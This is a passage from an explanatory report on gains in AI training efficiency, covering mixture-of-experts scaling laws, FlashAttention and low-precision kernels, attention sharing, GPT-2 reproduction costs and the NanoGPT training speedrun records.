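| 25% | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.4× | 2.9× |
| 10% | 2.1× | 2.9× | 4.0× | 5.6× |
| 3.1% | 2.9× | 4.5× | 7.2× | 11.5× |
| 0.8% | 3.6× | 6.3× | 11× | 20× |

Activating a smaller share of the experts always helps, but with diminishing returns. Even with an unlimited number of experts, the gain at 10^22 FLOPs would stop at about 14×. Barret Zoph and colleagues reported in 2022 that the benefit of adding experts drops sharply beyond 256, a finding that *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites. Granularity matters less. Replacing large experts (G = 2) with more numerous small ones (G = 12) raises the gain at 10^22 FLOPs and 3.1 percent activation from 5.3× to 7.2×. Experts smaller than that make the model worse.

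The main experiments used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the last two columns are extrapolations. To test the formula, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The MoE model had a slightly higher benchmark average (45.5 against 44.0) but did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

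The claim that the test confirmed a gain of over 7× is based on the dense model having 7.2 times as many active parameters. But this ratio leaves out the compute used to compare tokens in attention. Including it at 8,192 tokens, the longest sequence these models support, reduces the ratio of FLOPs to about 5.3, or 6.0 if the software skips the comparisons that the causal mask rules out. The test also trained both models on the same amount of data, which was far more than the compute-optimal amount for either.

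### Whether the gain grows with scale

The formula implies that at 3.1 percent activation, the gain rises by about 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain also grows with compute in a scaling law for fine-grained experts that Jakub Krajewski and colleagues published in 2024, but it is much larger. Forethought cites both studies to argue that the 2× cap is too low, and reports the gain from Krajewski's law as 20× at 10^20 FLOPs. Tian and colleagues get only 4.5× at that compute in the table above. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's sparser models and partly to its use of the same hyperparameters for every run.

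An earlier study by Aidan Clark and colleagues (2022) found the opposite, that the advantage of experts disappears in large enough models. Clark's team trained every model on the same amount of text. Under Tian and colleagues' allocation rules, the best MoE model at 10^22 FLOPs uses 44 percent less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as many tokens. A fixed dataset therefore leaves large MoE models undertrained. MoE models also learn more slowly at first. Ling-mini-beta trailed the dense model early in training and caught up later, so short experiments are likely to understate the gain.

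Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, provide a more recent reason for doubt. They fitted a different formula to about 150 MoE training runs:

L = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/a^0.125 + 0.712/(a^0.557 · N^0.170 · G^0.951) + 0.313

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and a is the share of parameters active for each token. G is the width of an ordinary MLP divided by the width of an expert. With G = 4 and the best model size for each budget, a model that uses 5 percent of its parameters for each token has a gain of 4.1× over one that uses 50 percent, if the sparser model trains with 10^20 FLOPs. The gain falls to 3.3× at 10^22 FLOPs and 2.4× at 10^24.

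The gain falls because the third term depends only on a, so a sparser model has a higher loss floor, which matters more as the other terms shrink. This decline may be an artifact of the fit. The researchers report that their data do not determine the constants in that term individually, and their largest fitted run used only 8 × 10^20 FLOPs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to describe when adding experts mainly changes the scaling curve's constants rather than its exponents, which would keep the gain roughly constant.

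The evidence that the gain grows is therefore mixed, but even if the gain doesn't grow, the 2× cap is too low for current designs. Both formulas give more than 4× for very sparse models at 10^20 FLOPs. The cap is more reasonable for the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, which ends in 2023. Mixtral, a leading open model of that year, used two of eight experts per token. For that activation ratio of 25 percent and the largest experts Tian and colleagues tested, their formula gives 2.1× at the compute typical of 2023. Mixtral's experts were even larger, which probably reduced the gain.

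### Memory, communication and idle chips

The saving in chip time is the saving in FLOPs multiplied by the ratio of the MoE model's utilization to the dense model's. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed used for the model's necessary arithmetic, and it is usually lower for MoE models.

Memory use depends on total parameters. With 16-bit weights and gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights and AdamW's two averages, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter. That is 280 gigabytes for Ling-mini-beta and 98 for the dense model it matched, excluding the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Developers can discard those results and recalculate them later. In one of Tao and colleagues' tests, doing this for every block reduced peak memory by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. The repeated arithmetic doesn't count towards the model's FLOPs.

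Large MoE models spread their experts over many chips, so token vectors have to travel to their experts and back in both the forward and the backward pass. If each of a token's 12 experts in Ling-mini-beta were on a different chip, each token would generate about 3.7 megabytes of traffic in 16-bit format. A chip doing 10^15 useful FLOPs per second would process 200,000 tokens and generate about 0.7 terabytes of traffic every second.

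Splitting the work among experts also makes the matrix multiplications smaller. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time and each token uses 2 of 96 experts, each expert receives about 170 tokens on average. Graphics processors handle small multiplications inefficiently. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overstate utilization by up to ten times.

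They combined their loss formula with a model of hardware performance that had an average error below 15 percent. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the densest MoE design, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the one with the largest. If a dense model ran as fast per FLOP as the densest MoE design, an MoE design that saved 7.2× in FLOPs but took 1.70 times as long per FLOP would save 4.2× in time.

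For a fixed amount of compute, the sparsest design considered always had the lowest predicted loss. For a fixed number of chips and days, the best design had 91.5 to 96.3 percent of its parameters inactive. The best design for 256 chips and 20 days had 14.5 billion active parameters, with 95.6 percent of its total parameters inactive, and a predicted utilization of only 12.4 percent. A denser design completed 58 percent more FLOPs in the same time but had a higher predicted loss.

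In four real training runs, the utilization penalty was smaller than predicted. A model with 250 billion parameters, 8.5 billion of them active, reached 84 percent of the best run's utilization instead of the predicted 60 percent. A model with smaller experts and 5.6 billion active parameters reached 69 percent. When Sarkar and colleagues compared the two by FLOPs, the model with smaller experts had the lower loss for most of the run, but the larger model overtook it much earlier by hardware time.

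Better software can recover some of the lost speed. In early tests at the Allen Institute for AI, adding experts slowed training even though the useful computation per token hardly changed. Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the training system so that each chip keeps its share of the experts in place and exchanges only the selected token vectors. The new system has trained configurations with up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 chips.

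Some drawbacks remain after training, because all the experts have to stay in memory while the model is in use. *The qs Inequality* (2026) argues that, to be fair, the model should at that stage be compared with a dense model of equal quality, not equal size.

### Sparsity in large open models

Developers of open-weight models usually publish parameter and token counts, from which the 6ND rule gives approximate training compute.

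| Model | Total parameters | Active | Tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion (3.1%) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation-80B (2026) | 80 billion | 3 billion (4%) | 17.5 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |

All three are within or close to the range of sparsity that Sarkar and colleagues calculated as best for a fixed hardware budget. DeepSeek also reported that pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which works out at about 35 percent of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. However, DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, for which the peak is twice as high.

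DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts plus one shared expert in each MoE layer. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 12× for that design and amount of compute. This figure is an extrapolation to 10,000 times the compute of their main experiments, and checking it directly would require training a dense model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs.

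## Efficient attention kernels and other gains in speed

A training run can finish sooner without doing less arithmetic if its chips spend less time idle. The best-known example is FlashAttention, a kernel (a program that performs one operation on a graphics processor) that computes ordinary attention. It sped up published training runs by 1.15× to 3.5×, although its compute-equivalent gain in FLOPs is about 1×. Multi-query attention and low-precision training also save few or no FLOPs, but they can save a lot of memory or time.

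### Why attention waits for memory

A graphics processor has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. On Nvidia's A100 chip, according to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the slow memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The fast memory delivers about 19 terabytes per second but holds only 20 megabytes, spread over 108 small processors.

The A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second (312 TFLOP/s) in matrix multiplications. Its slow memory transfers 1.5 terabytes per second, so to sustain that rate the chip must do about 200 FLOPs for every byte it moves to or from this memory. Attention does far fewer FLOPs per byte. With 64 entries per head, each match score takes 128 FLOPs to compute and occupies two bytes, which is 64 FLOPs per byte. Turning scores into weights takes only a few operations per byte.

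A standard implementation of attention writes the table of scores to slow memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes the weights, and reads them back to combine the values. Dao and colleagues tested a layer of GPT-2 medium with 16 heads, 1,024 tokens per sequence and 64 sequences at a time. At that size, the scores and the weights each take 2.1 gigabytes, so the forward pass moves 8.6 gigabytes. That takes about 5.7 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, while the matrix multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds at full speed.

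### Tiling and the running softmax

FlashAttention never writes the table of scores to slow memory. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in fast memory, a technique called tiling. The difficulty is the softmax, the step that exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, because the sum runs over all the tokens. FlashAttention solves this by keeping three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the unscaled output (O). In the version now in use, the kernel works as follows:

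1. Load a block of queries, usually 64 or 128, and set m = −∞, ℓ = 0 and O = 0 for each.
2. Load a block of keys and values, and compute the scores S_j for block j.
3. Update the running quantities:
   - m_j = max(m_(j−1), highest score in S_j)
   - ℓ_j = e^(m_(j−1) − m_j) · ℓ_(j−1) + Σ e^(S_j − m_j)
   - O_j = e^(m_(j−1) − m_j) · O_(j−1) + Σ e^(S_j − m_j) · V_j
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining blocks, then write O/ℓ to slow memory.

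Subtracting the highest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing. When a later block contains a higher score, the factor e^(m_(j−1) − m_j) shrinks the earlier results to account for the new maximum.

For example, take one query with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, in two blocks of two. After the first block, m = 2, ℓ = e^(−1) + 1 = 1.368 and O = 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68. The second block raises m to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old results by e^(−2) = 0.135:

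ℓ = 0.135 × 1.368 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.553

O = 0.135 × 23.68 + 1 × 30 + 0.368 × 40 = 47.92

The output is 47.92/1.553 = 30.86, the same as from an ordinary softmax over all four scores.

The backward pass needs the attention weights again. Instead of storing them, FlashAttention stores one number per query, L = m + ln ℓ, and recalculates each weight as e^(S − L). In the example, L is 4.44, and the weight for the score of 3 is e^(−1.44) = 0.237. Recalculating the scores raises the number of matrix multiplications needed to train an attention layer from six to seven.

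In the GPT-2 medium test, memory traffic for the forward and backward passes fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a 5.7× speedup. The FLOP count rose 13 percent, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, which is close to the one-sixth increase that an extra multiplication should add. However, both counts look too low for the stated batch, for which the usual formula gives over 800 billion.

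The kernel now needs memory proportional to the length of the text rather than to its square. The amount of data it moves between slow and fast memory still grows with the square, but with a much smaller constant. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can move asymptotically less data for every size of fast memory.

### Speed and utilization of each version

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the original FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40 percent of the A100's peak speed, compared with 80 to 90 percent for well-optimized matrix multiplication. The A100 performs other operations at a sixteenth of the rate of matrix multiplication, so FlashAttention-2 does fewer of them. It also divides long sequences among more of the chip's processors.

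On the next chip, the H100, exponentials became a serious obstacle to speed. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, calculated that with 128 entries per head, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-3 has two groups of threads take turns, one calculating exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s. The preprint reported a maximum of 740 TFLOP/s, and the final version reported 840.

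The B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication per processor but not that of exponentials. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, found that the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles for a typical block in the forward pass. In the backward pass, moving data within the chip takes 3,328 cycles, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. FlashAttention-4 calculates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial on other circuits. It also skips the rescaling step unless the factor would exceed 256. In the example above, it would keep m at 2 and get ℓ = 11.48 and O = 354.1, which still gives 30.86.

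| Version | Chip | Highest reported speed, TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | about 125 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unmodified | H100 | 335 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024), 16-bit | H100 | 840 | 85% |
| FlashAttention-3, 8-bit | H100 | 1,300 | about 66% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026), 16-bit | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

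More recent improvements have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that is 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. With the causal mask, its backward pass is 8.0 percent faster but its forward pass is 1.5 percent slower.

Developers have to recover much of the utilization with each new chip. FlashAttention-2 reached as much as 73 percent of peak throughput on the A100 but only about 35 percent on the H100. The cloud company Together AI found that its B200 kernels for matrix multiplication reached only 42 to 44 percent of the limit on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system until it adapted them.

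### From a faster layer to a faster training run

How much a faster attention layer speeds up a training run depends on attention's share of the training time. Dao measured training speeds on A100 chips for GPT-3-style models at two context lengths.

| Parameters | Context, in tokens | Without FlashAttention, TFLOP/s | FlashAttention-2, TFLOP/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2,000 | 142 | 196 | 1.4× |
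| 1.3 billion | 8,000 | 72 | 220 | 3.1× |
| 2.7 billion | 2,000 | 149 | 205 | 1.4× |
| 2.7 billion | 8,000 | 80 | 225 | 2.8× |

The highest speed, 225 TFLOP/s, is 72 percent of the chip's peak. This figure includes operations for the comparisons that the causal mask rules out, most of which the kernel skips. Without those operations, the calculated speed would be about 188 TFLOP/s, or 60 percent of the peak.

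The measured speedup depends on the baseline as much as on the context length. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small in 2.7 days with the first FlashAttention, compared with 9.5 days for Hugging Face's widely used code (a 3.5× speedup) and 4.7 days for Nvidia's better-optimized Megatron (1.7×). For BERT, trained on short texts, the speedup over Nvidia's record-setting code was only 1.15×.

None of these savings count as a compute-equivalent gain in FLOPs. The kernel produces the same outputs as standard attention, apart from rounding, so the model needs as many training steps as before, and the usual formulas assign the same FLOPs to each step. A literal count of operations would be slightly lower, because skipping masked blocks removes more operations than recomputation adds. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the gain by that count is about 1.05× with the shorter context and 1.16× with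 the longer one.

Sanderson and colleagues measured a 1.06× gain in steps for their compact model and 1.00× for the larger one. An exact kernel cannot make a model learn more per step, so the 6 percent is almost certainly noise and roughly indicates the error in their other multipliers. The compact model's training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes.

Methods that reduce the arithmetic in attention have often saved less time than efficient kernels. Many researchers have proposed approximations of attention whose FLOPs grow linearly with the length of the text. *The Kernel Reality Check* (2026) tested several on an A100 and found that FlashAttention was 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as the best of them when training a small GPT-2 with a 4,000-token context. The approximations do better when generating text, where one called Hedgehog used less than a fifth of FlashAttention's memory after 16,000 tokens.

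### Sharing keys and values

Unlike in training, a model generating text produces one token at a time, and for each new token it reads the keys and values of all the earlier ones from the KV cache. In ordinary multi-head attention, it performs only about one FLOP per byte of cache it reads. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer introduced in 2019, has all the query heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares a set.

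Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads of 128 entries but only 8 sets of keys and values. With 16-bit numbers, its cache takes 131 kilobytes per token, or about 17 gigabytes for a text of 131,000 tokens. Ordinary attention would need 69 gigabytes, and multi-query attention about 2. These savings matter little for a small model processing a short text, but they determine how many users one chip can serve with a large model.

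The effect on training is much smaller. Sharing makes the key and value matrices smaller, so with groups of four query heads, the 4d² term in the FLOP formula becomes 2.5d². But every query head still compares its token with all the earlier ones. In Shazeer's experiment, training time per token barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, while decoding time fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12× speedup. Sharing also makes the model less flexible, and perplexity rose slightly, from 1.424 to 1.439.

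Sanderson and colleagues measured a training gain of 0.67× for multi-query attention in their compact model and 0.93× in the larger one. Josephson cites the method as an innovation that helps little at small scale and more at large scale. That is true of its memory savings, but the two multipliers are poor evidence that its training gain also grows with scale. The 0.93× figure has the same flaw as the team's figure for sparse attention, because multi-query attention also reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline (3.535 against 3.542).

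### Training with fewer bits

Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers have fewer bits. Shah and colleagues note that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed for the same power and chip area. Nvidia has moved from 16-bit formats to 8-bit in the H100 and 4-bit in the B200. The number of FLOPs stays the same, so the compute-equivalent gain is again 1× at best, and it falls below that if rounding errors raise the loss.

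Attention runs less than twice as fast in 8-bit precision as in 16-bit. The highest 8-bit speed of FlashAttention-3 is 1.55 times its 16-bit speed, because the exponentials do not get faster. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) compiles forward-pass speeds for the newer GB300 that give almost the same ratio, 2,362 against 1,533 TFLOP/s. The ratio is similar even though the GB300 has a faster exponential unit. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), which develops 8-bit and 4-bit attention for training, the related B300 chip calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200.

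An 8-bit format can represent only a few hundred values, so one unusually large entry in a matrix can leave only a handful of values to represent all the others. FlashAttention-3 gives each block of numbers its own scale and spreads large entries over several positions, which reduced the error by a factor of 2.6 compared with using one scale for the whole matrix. Errors can still accumulate over a training run, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines how low-precision training with FlashAttention breaks down.

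DeepSeek reported that in its smaller tests for DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit training kept the loss within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. If total loss scales with compute to the power of -0.05, making up a 0.25 percent difference takes about 5 percent more compute. 8-bit training would therefore be a net gain whenever it makes the whole run more than about 5 percent faster.

### The cost of reproducing GPT-2 XL

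The falling cost of one model gives a rough idea of how much better use of hardware has contributed overall. Training GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, for $672. Starting from $50,000, that is a 74-fold reduction, which breaks down as follows:

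- Hardware accounts for 10× to 11×. A Google TPU v3 device offered 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour in 2019, and an H100 has a nominal peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s and rented for $3.44 an hour in 2024.
- Fewer FLOPs account for about 3×. Karpathy used fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages, compared with perhaps 100 billion for OpenAI.
- The remaining 2.25× would come from better use of the hardware.

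All these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI did not publish the number of training tokens, and I got 100 billion by assuming about ten passes over its text. With 20 passes, better use of hardware would have contributed nothing. The prices and the number of passes could each be wrong by a factor of three or four, so the remainder could be anywhere from negligible to quite large. The 3× also depends on HellaSwag, a benchmark that the educational text may suit particularly well.

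The hardware gain is probably overstated as well. Shah and colleagues give the H100's peak for 16-bit matrix multiplication as 989 TFLOP/s. The figure of 1,979 applies to 8-bit numbers or to matrices in which half the entries are zero. With the lower peak, hardware accounts for only about 5.5× and better use of it for 4.5×. This is consistent with utilization estimated by the 6ND rule, which is about 10 percent of peak speed for the 2019 run and about 39 percent for Karpathy's.

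### Saving compute or making longer contexts possible

Researchers disagree about whether kernels like FlashAttention should count as savings. Sanderson and colleagues count the reduction in time as a substantial saving in practice. Dao's measurements support this view for models that developers were already training, since a 1.4× speedup on 2,000-token sequences cuts the training bill by almost 30 percent.

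The opposing view is that such kernels mainly allow developers to train models that would otherwise be impractical. Dao says FlashAttention-2 makes it possible to train with a context of 16,000 tokens for the same price as 8,000 before. With the first version, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with a context of 4,000 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron needed with 1,000, and lowered its perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5. They also trained the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,000 tokens. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than chance, so the compute multiplier for that result is undefined.

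Whether an efficient attention kernel lowers the price of a model or makes the model practical to run depends on what the developer would have done without it. At 2,000 tokens, the developer would have run the same model at a higher price. At 65,000 tokens, the score table for a single head takes up 8.6 gigabytes, so a standard implementation could hardly run. Further savings from higher utilization are also capped, unlike those from better architectures and optimizers. A run that already uses 39 percent of its chips' peak speed can become at most 2.6 times faster on the same chips and in the same number format.

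## Training speedruns

A training speedrun is a public contest to train a model to a set quality in as little time as possible. Contestants can combine better architectures, optimizers and kernels, and each new record builds on the code of the last. The best-known contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, cut the training time of a small language model from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. Contestants publish their code and logs, so outsiders can check how much time each change saved. Most of the savings before 2026 came from techniques that already existed elsewhere. The most recent sixfold speedup came from a lookup table of phrases.

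### How the NanoGPT speedrun works

Keller Jordan, who also developed Muon, sets out the rules of the speedrun in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The reproduction took 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. A new record has to reach the same loss on the same chips in less time. Contestants can change the architecture, optimizer, batch size, sequence length and number format, but not the stream of training and validation tokens.

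The loss is an average over the first 10,485,760 tokens of validation text. Because it varies between random seeds, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss across runs is no higher than 3.28.

A change that lowers the loss saves time only if the contestant then shortens the run until the loss rises back to the target. In a typical case, described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), three students added a learned gate to most of the attention layers. This lowered the loss enough to drop 30 training steps, which cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

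This format largely solves the problem of weak baselines. Anyone who thinks a new optimizer won only because the old one had a poor learning rate can tune the old one and retake the record. Jordan gives this open competition as the main reason the speedrun is more than another arbitrary benchmark.

The rules exclude some real savings and some of the time a run takes. In January 2025, when the record was just under 3 minutes, one contestant finished in 2.77 minutes with a tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary. Jordan lists the run as notable but not a record, because it changed the tokens. The recorded time also excludes compilation, which then took about five minutes, longer than the training itself.

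### The main records

The table gives the largest speedups and a few smaller ones. The times up to January 2025 come from Jordan's list, and the later ones come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Each factor is the previous record time divided by the new one.

| What changed | New time | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's baseline | 45 min | |
| Tuned learning rate, RoPE | 31.4 min | 1.43× |
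| Muon | 24.9 min | 1.26× |
| QK-norm, ReLU² activation, new starting weights, padded token table | 15.2 min | 1.47× |
| Muon's extra work split between chips | 13.1 min | 1.16× |
| Extra skip connections, momentum warmup, capped output scores | 8.2 min | 1.32× |
| FlexAttention with 64,000-token sequences | 5.03 min | 1.43× |
| 8-bit output layer, learning rate decayed to 10 percent instead of zero | 3.14 min | 1.08× |
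| Bigram hash embedding | 99.3 s | 1.06× |
| More 8-bit arithmetic, narrower queries and keys | 67.8 s | 1.09× |
| Larger n-gram table, sampled softmax, new optimizer, fewer layers | 39.9 s | 1.69× |
| N-gram hints | 6.7 s | 5.95× |

ReLU² sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. FlexAttention is a tool for restricting which tokens attend to which in PyTorch, the software that contestants use to write and run their models. Contestants used it to replace separate passages of 1,024 tokens with much longer sequences in which each token attends only to a limited window. In another record run five days later, the window started short and grew during training.

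By the end of January 2025, the run took three minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. The next 70 records in Brunborg's list reduced the time from 180.8 to 67.6 seconds, a factor of 2.7, or an average of about 1.4 percent per record.

Several of the larger recent gains came from storing statistics about short phrases instead of having the network learn them. The bigram hash embedding uses the current and previous tokens to pick a row in a table, then adds that row's learned vector to the residual stream. The lookup takes almost no arithmetic. The 39.9-second record used a table of 84.6 million rows for longer n-grams (sequences of n tokens).

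Brunborg took this much further. The server's CPUs had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The effect is largest on quotations and other passages that occur only a few times in the training text. On examples from *Moby-Dick* and similar texts, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 to 3 percent. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83 to 97 percent. Most of the overall gain, though, comes from ordinary short phrases, such as those in birthday wishes and advertisements.

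The sixfold saving in time is hard to compare with the other multipliers because the table draws on nearly four times as much text as the 45-minute baseline trained on, and counting the network's FLOPs would miss the work of building the table. Large models already memorize many common phrases and train on far more text, so hints of this kind would probably save them less.

### Where the first 31× came from

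In April 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. METR's analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to help review the code changes, and labelled each record by the origin of its main idea.

| Origin | Combined factor | Example |
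|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | FlashAttention-3 |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0× | Skip connections in the U-shaped pattern of some image networks |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | Muon |

On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the speedup and inventions for about a seventh. The 1.6× from inventions is the product of 1.26× from Muon and about 1.27× from all the others. METR classes a third of the records after the 20th, about 19, as inventions, so these later inventions gained only a little over 1 percent each on average.

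METR also graded each idea by how obvious it was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading PyTorch or adding a schedule for the batch size, produced about 21× of the 31× speedup. The ideas it graded as deep or as breakthroughs produced the remaining factor of about 1.5×.

The labels are less exact than the times. Many records combine several changes, such as RoPE and a better learning rate in the second record. The boundary between adapting and inventing also depends on judgement. METR counts Muon as the only invention among the first 20 records, so it must classify the record after Muon's, which improved Muon and gained another 1.12×, as something else.

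Hans Gundlach, who led the study of LSTMs and transformers described earlier, examined whether contestants saved time by doing less arithmetic or by doing the same arithmetic faster. Nearly all the savings came from using fewer FLOPs, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1×. Gundlach used Claude to assign each record to one category, checked a sample of its choices, and used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to estimate the tokens and FLOPs. Architecture contributed more than any other category.

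Jordan's figures give much the same result for the first eight months. The number of tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while the time fell by a factor of 15, so processing each token faster contributed a factor of 1.1.

However, 1.1× is a net figure and understates how much contestants gained from better software. Splitting Muon's work between chips, upgrading PyTorch and switching to 16-bit activations gave speedups of 1.16×, 1.09× and 1.05×, respectively, or 1.33× combined. None of these changes was meant to make the model learn more from each token. Other changes, including Muon itself, presumably added work per token and offset part of this gain.

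The possible speedup also depends on the starting code. Karpathy's code already used FlashAttention and other fast kernels, which left little room for improvement. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, with a different balance between using less data and processing it faster. Contestants cut the time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81× speedup, while using 22 times fewer training datasets, so the remaining factor of about 3.7 must have come from processing each dataset faster.

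### Progress per year

The speedrun improved by about 6.6× per year over the period METR studied. Gundlach estimates a much slower rate for training methods at this scale, about 1.6× per year from 2019 to 2026. The estimates differ because the baseline, which Karpathy wrote in 2024, is close to OpenAI's 2019 design. Much of the speedrun's early progress came from applying research published between those years, so Gundlach spreads the gain of about 30× over seven years.

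The result is close to the 1.58× per year that Gundlach calculates from the earlier experiments for models trained with 10^18 FLOPs. But most of that earlier gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, which the speedrun does not include. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the total gain is 2.85× based on the experiments and 6.8× based on the speedrun rate. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun techniques do not work in larger models, that contestants over-optimized for the benchmark, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

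METR cites a similar annual rate from the researcher Parker Whitfill, who estimates a 707× speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware. That figure includes gains from techniques such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, most of which the speedrun's baseline already used.

These speedrun figures exclude gains from better training data, because the rules hold the data fixed. Gundlach estimates that choosing and using data better would contribute another factor of roughly 10, for a total of about 300×, or 2.2× per year. This estimate is much less certain because it depends on guesses about GPT-2's training data.

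### Larger models and other contests

To test whether the gains carry over to larger models, Jordan scaled up the speedrun code of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag for $233, a 2.5× saving over Karpathy's version, which Jordan prices at $576 (Karpathy reported $672). The 124-million-parameter speedrun of the same date was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its baseline, so the larger model kept about 70 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. However, the figure for the larger model compares the cost of reaching a benchmark score, while the figure for the smaller one compares the time to reach a loss. Gundlach compared loss curves instead and found similar gains at both sizes, though slightly larger ones for the small model.

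The speedrun also has a track for a model with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. The gains there are again about the same size. Most of them came essentially at once, when contestants carried over the improvements from the smaller model. This shows that the changes work as a set at nearly three times the model size, but not which of them are responsible for the gains.

Karpathy's nanochat project, which trains a small chatbot from scratch, is a further test that uses a different measure of quality. It borrows many improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy reports training a model in 3.04 hours, for about $73, that beats GPT-2's average score on 22 evaluations. OpenAI's 2019 run cost about 600 times as much, so the cost has fallen by about 2.5× per year.

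Much of that decline comes from cheaper hardware. The nanochat run takes about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. If GPT-2 XL was trained on 100 billion tokens, as guessed earlier, it took 9 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 21 times as many. The compute needed therefore fell by 1.5× per year, which is close to Gundlach's estimate but includes gains from better data.

Before the NanoGPT speedrun, Jordan ran one on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Jordan traces several details of the Muon optimizer to that contest, including the choice of Newton–Schulz coefficients. Developers later used Muon to train language models with up to a trillion parameters, so a technique can remain useful after an extreme change of task and scale.

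Q Labs runs the opposite kind of contest, called Slowrun, which limits the training text and rewards the lowest loss. It has separate tracks for compute budgets ranging from tiny to two hours on eight H100s to practically unlimited. Contestants' methods differ significantly between tracks, as one would expect if many gains depend on the compute budget.

### Contributions by AI agents

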